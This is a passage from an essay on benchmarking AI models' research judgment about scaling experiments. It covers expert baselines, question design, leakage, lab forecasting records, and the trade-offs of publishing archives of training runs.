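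TasteVal's experts come closest. Each of their attempts cost $9,123 on average, including pay at $119 an hour, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid the experts to study the literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. Their baseline is the best expert attempt at each task, while a model's score is its average over six attempts, so Opus 5.5 probably leads a typical expert by more than 2.3.

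People can answer retrospective questions much faster. Suppose three experts each answer 400 ranking questions, taking ten minutes per question. That is 200 hours of work, or $23,800 at the same pay, which is less than the cost of three TasteVal attempts. If only one of the two, the system or the experts' majority, is right on a quarter of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The standard error would be larger if questions share recipes.

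Leakage is a problem for experts too. Someone who works on pretraining data has probably read the DataDecide results, so the questions should come from newly trained runs. The experts should have the same evidence and curve-fitting code as the system. Reporting the average expert's score alongside the majority vote's and the best expert's would also help, because the top score in a small group is partly luck.

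Labs could collect a better baseline as part of their normal work by having a few staff members each write down, before any scale-up, the probability that each candidate will win. This takes minutes, involves the people who make the decisions, and rules out hindsight. As with a lab's other records, most of the usable data would come from mid-sized runs. Kanke suggests testing the choice of small experiments by giving agents and human researchers the same fixed budget and comparing how they spend it.

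### The same archives can train the skill

An archive of finished runs can be used to train AI systems in scaling judgment as well as to test them. Lin and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model using only 200 real experiments, at a total cost of about $56,100. The changes it proposed to ordinary language models produced an average gain of 0.0171 bits per byte, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6 Sol. DataDecide alone contains 1,050 trained models. Better judgment about experiments would speed up AI research, including research that AI systems do with little supervision. Kaplan argues that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and Lin and colleagues list misuse of automated model improvement among the risks of their work.

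Outsiders can't check a lab's claims unless it publishes its archives. Forecasters need the measurements too, since they have so far relied on expert judgment to set the values for research taste. Large labs gain little from a public archive because they have better records of their own. Pachocki judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the help that OpenAI's loss record gives its competitors. Kanke released all 415 experiments with their forecasts and outcomes.

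One reason to withhold the results of finished runs is that published answers can leak into new models' training data. Another is that publication most helps developers with few records of their own, and some of those developers may have weaker safeguards than the leading labs.

An archive of finished runs can't be both an excellent test and harmless to publish. If judgment learned from small runs carries over to the frontier, a good score is informative, but the archive is also useful training data. If that judgment doesn't carry over, publishing the archive would do little to speed up AI development, but a good score on it wouldn't be strong evidence of good scaling decisions.

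The case for publishing is stronger for archives the size of DataDecide. Similar data are already public, and withholding new archives would hurt outside evaluators more than it would slow down any large lab. The case is weaker for a frontier lab's record of failed configurations at large scale, because other developers could learn from it what they would otherwise need enormous amounts of compute to find out. The lab can still publish its test scores without releasing the runs.
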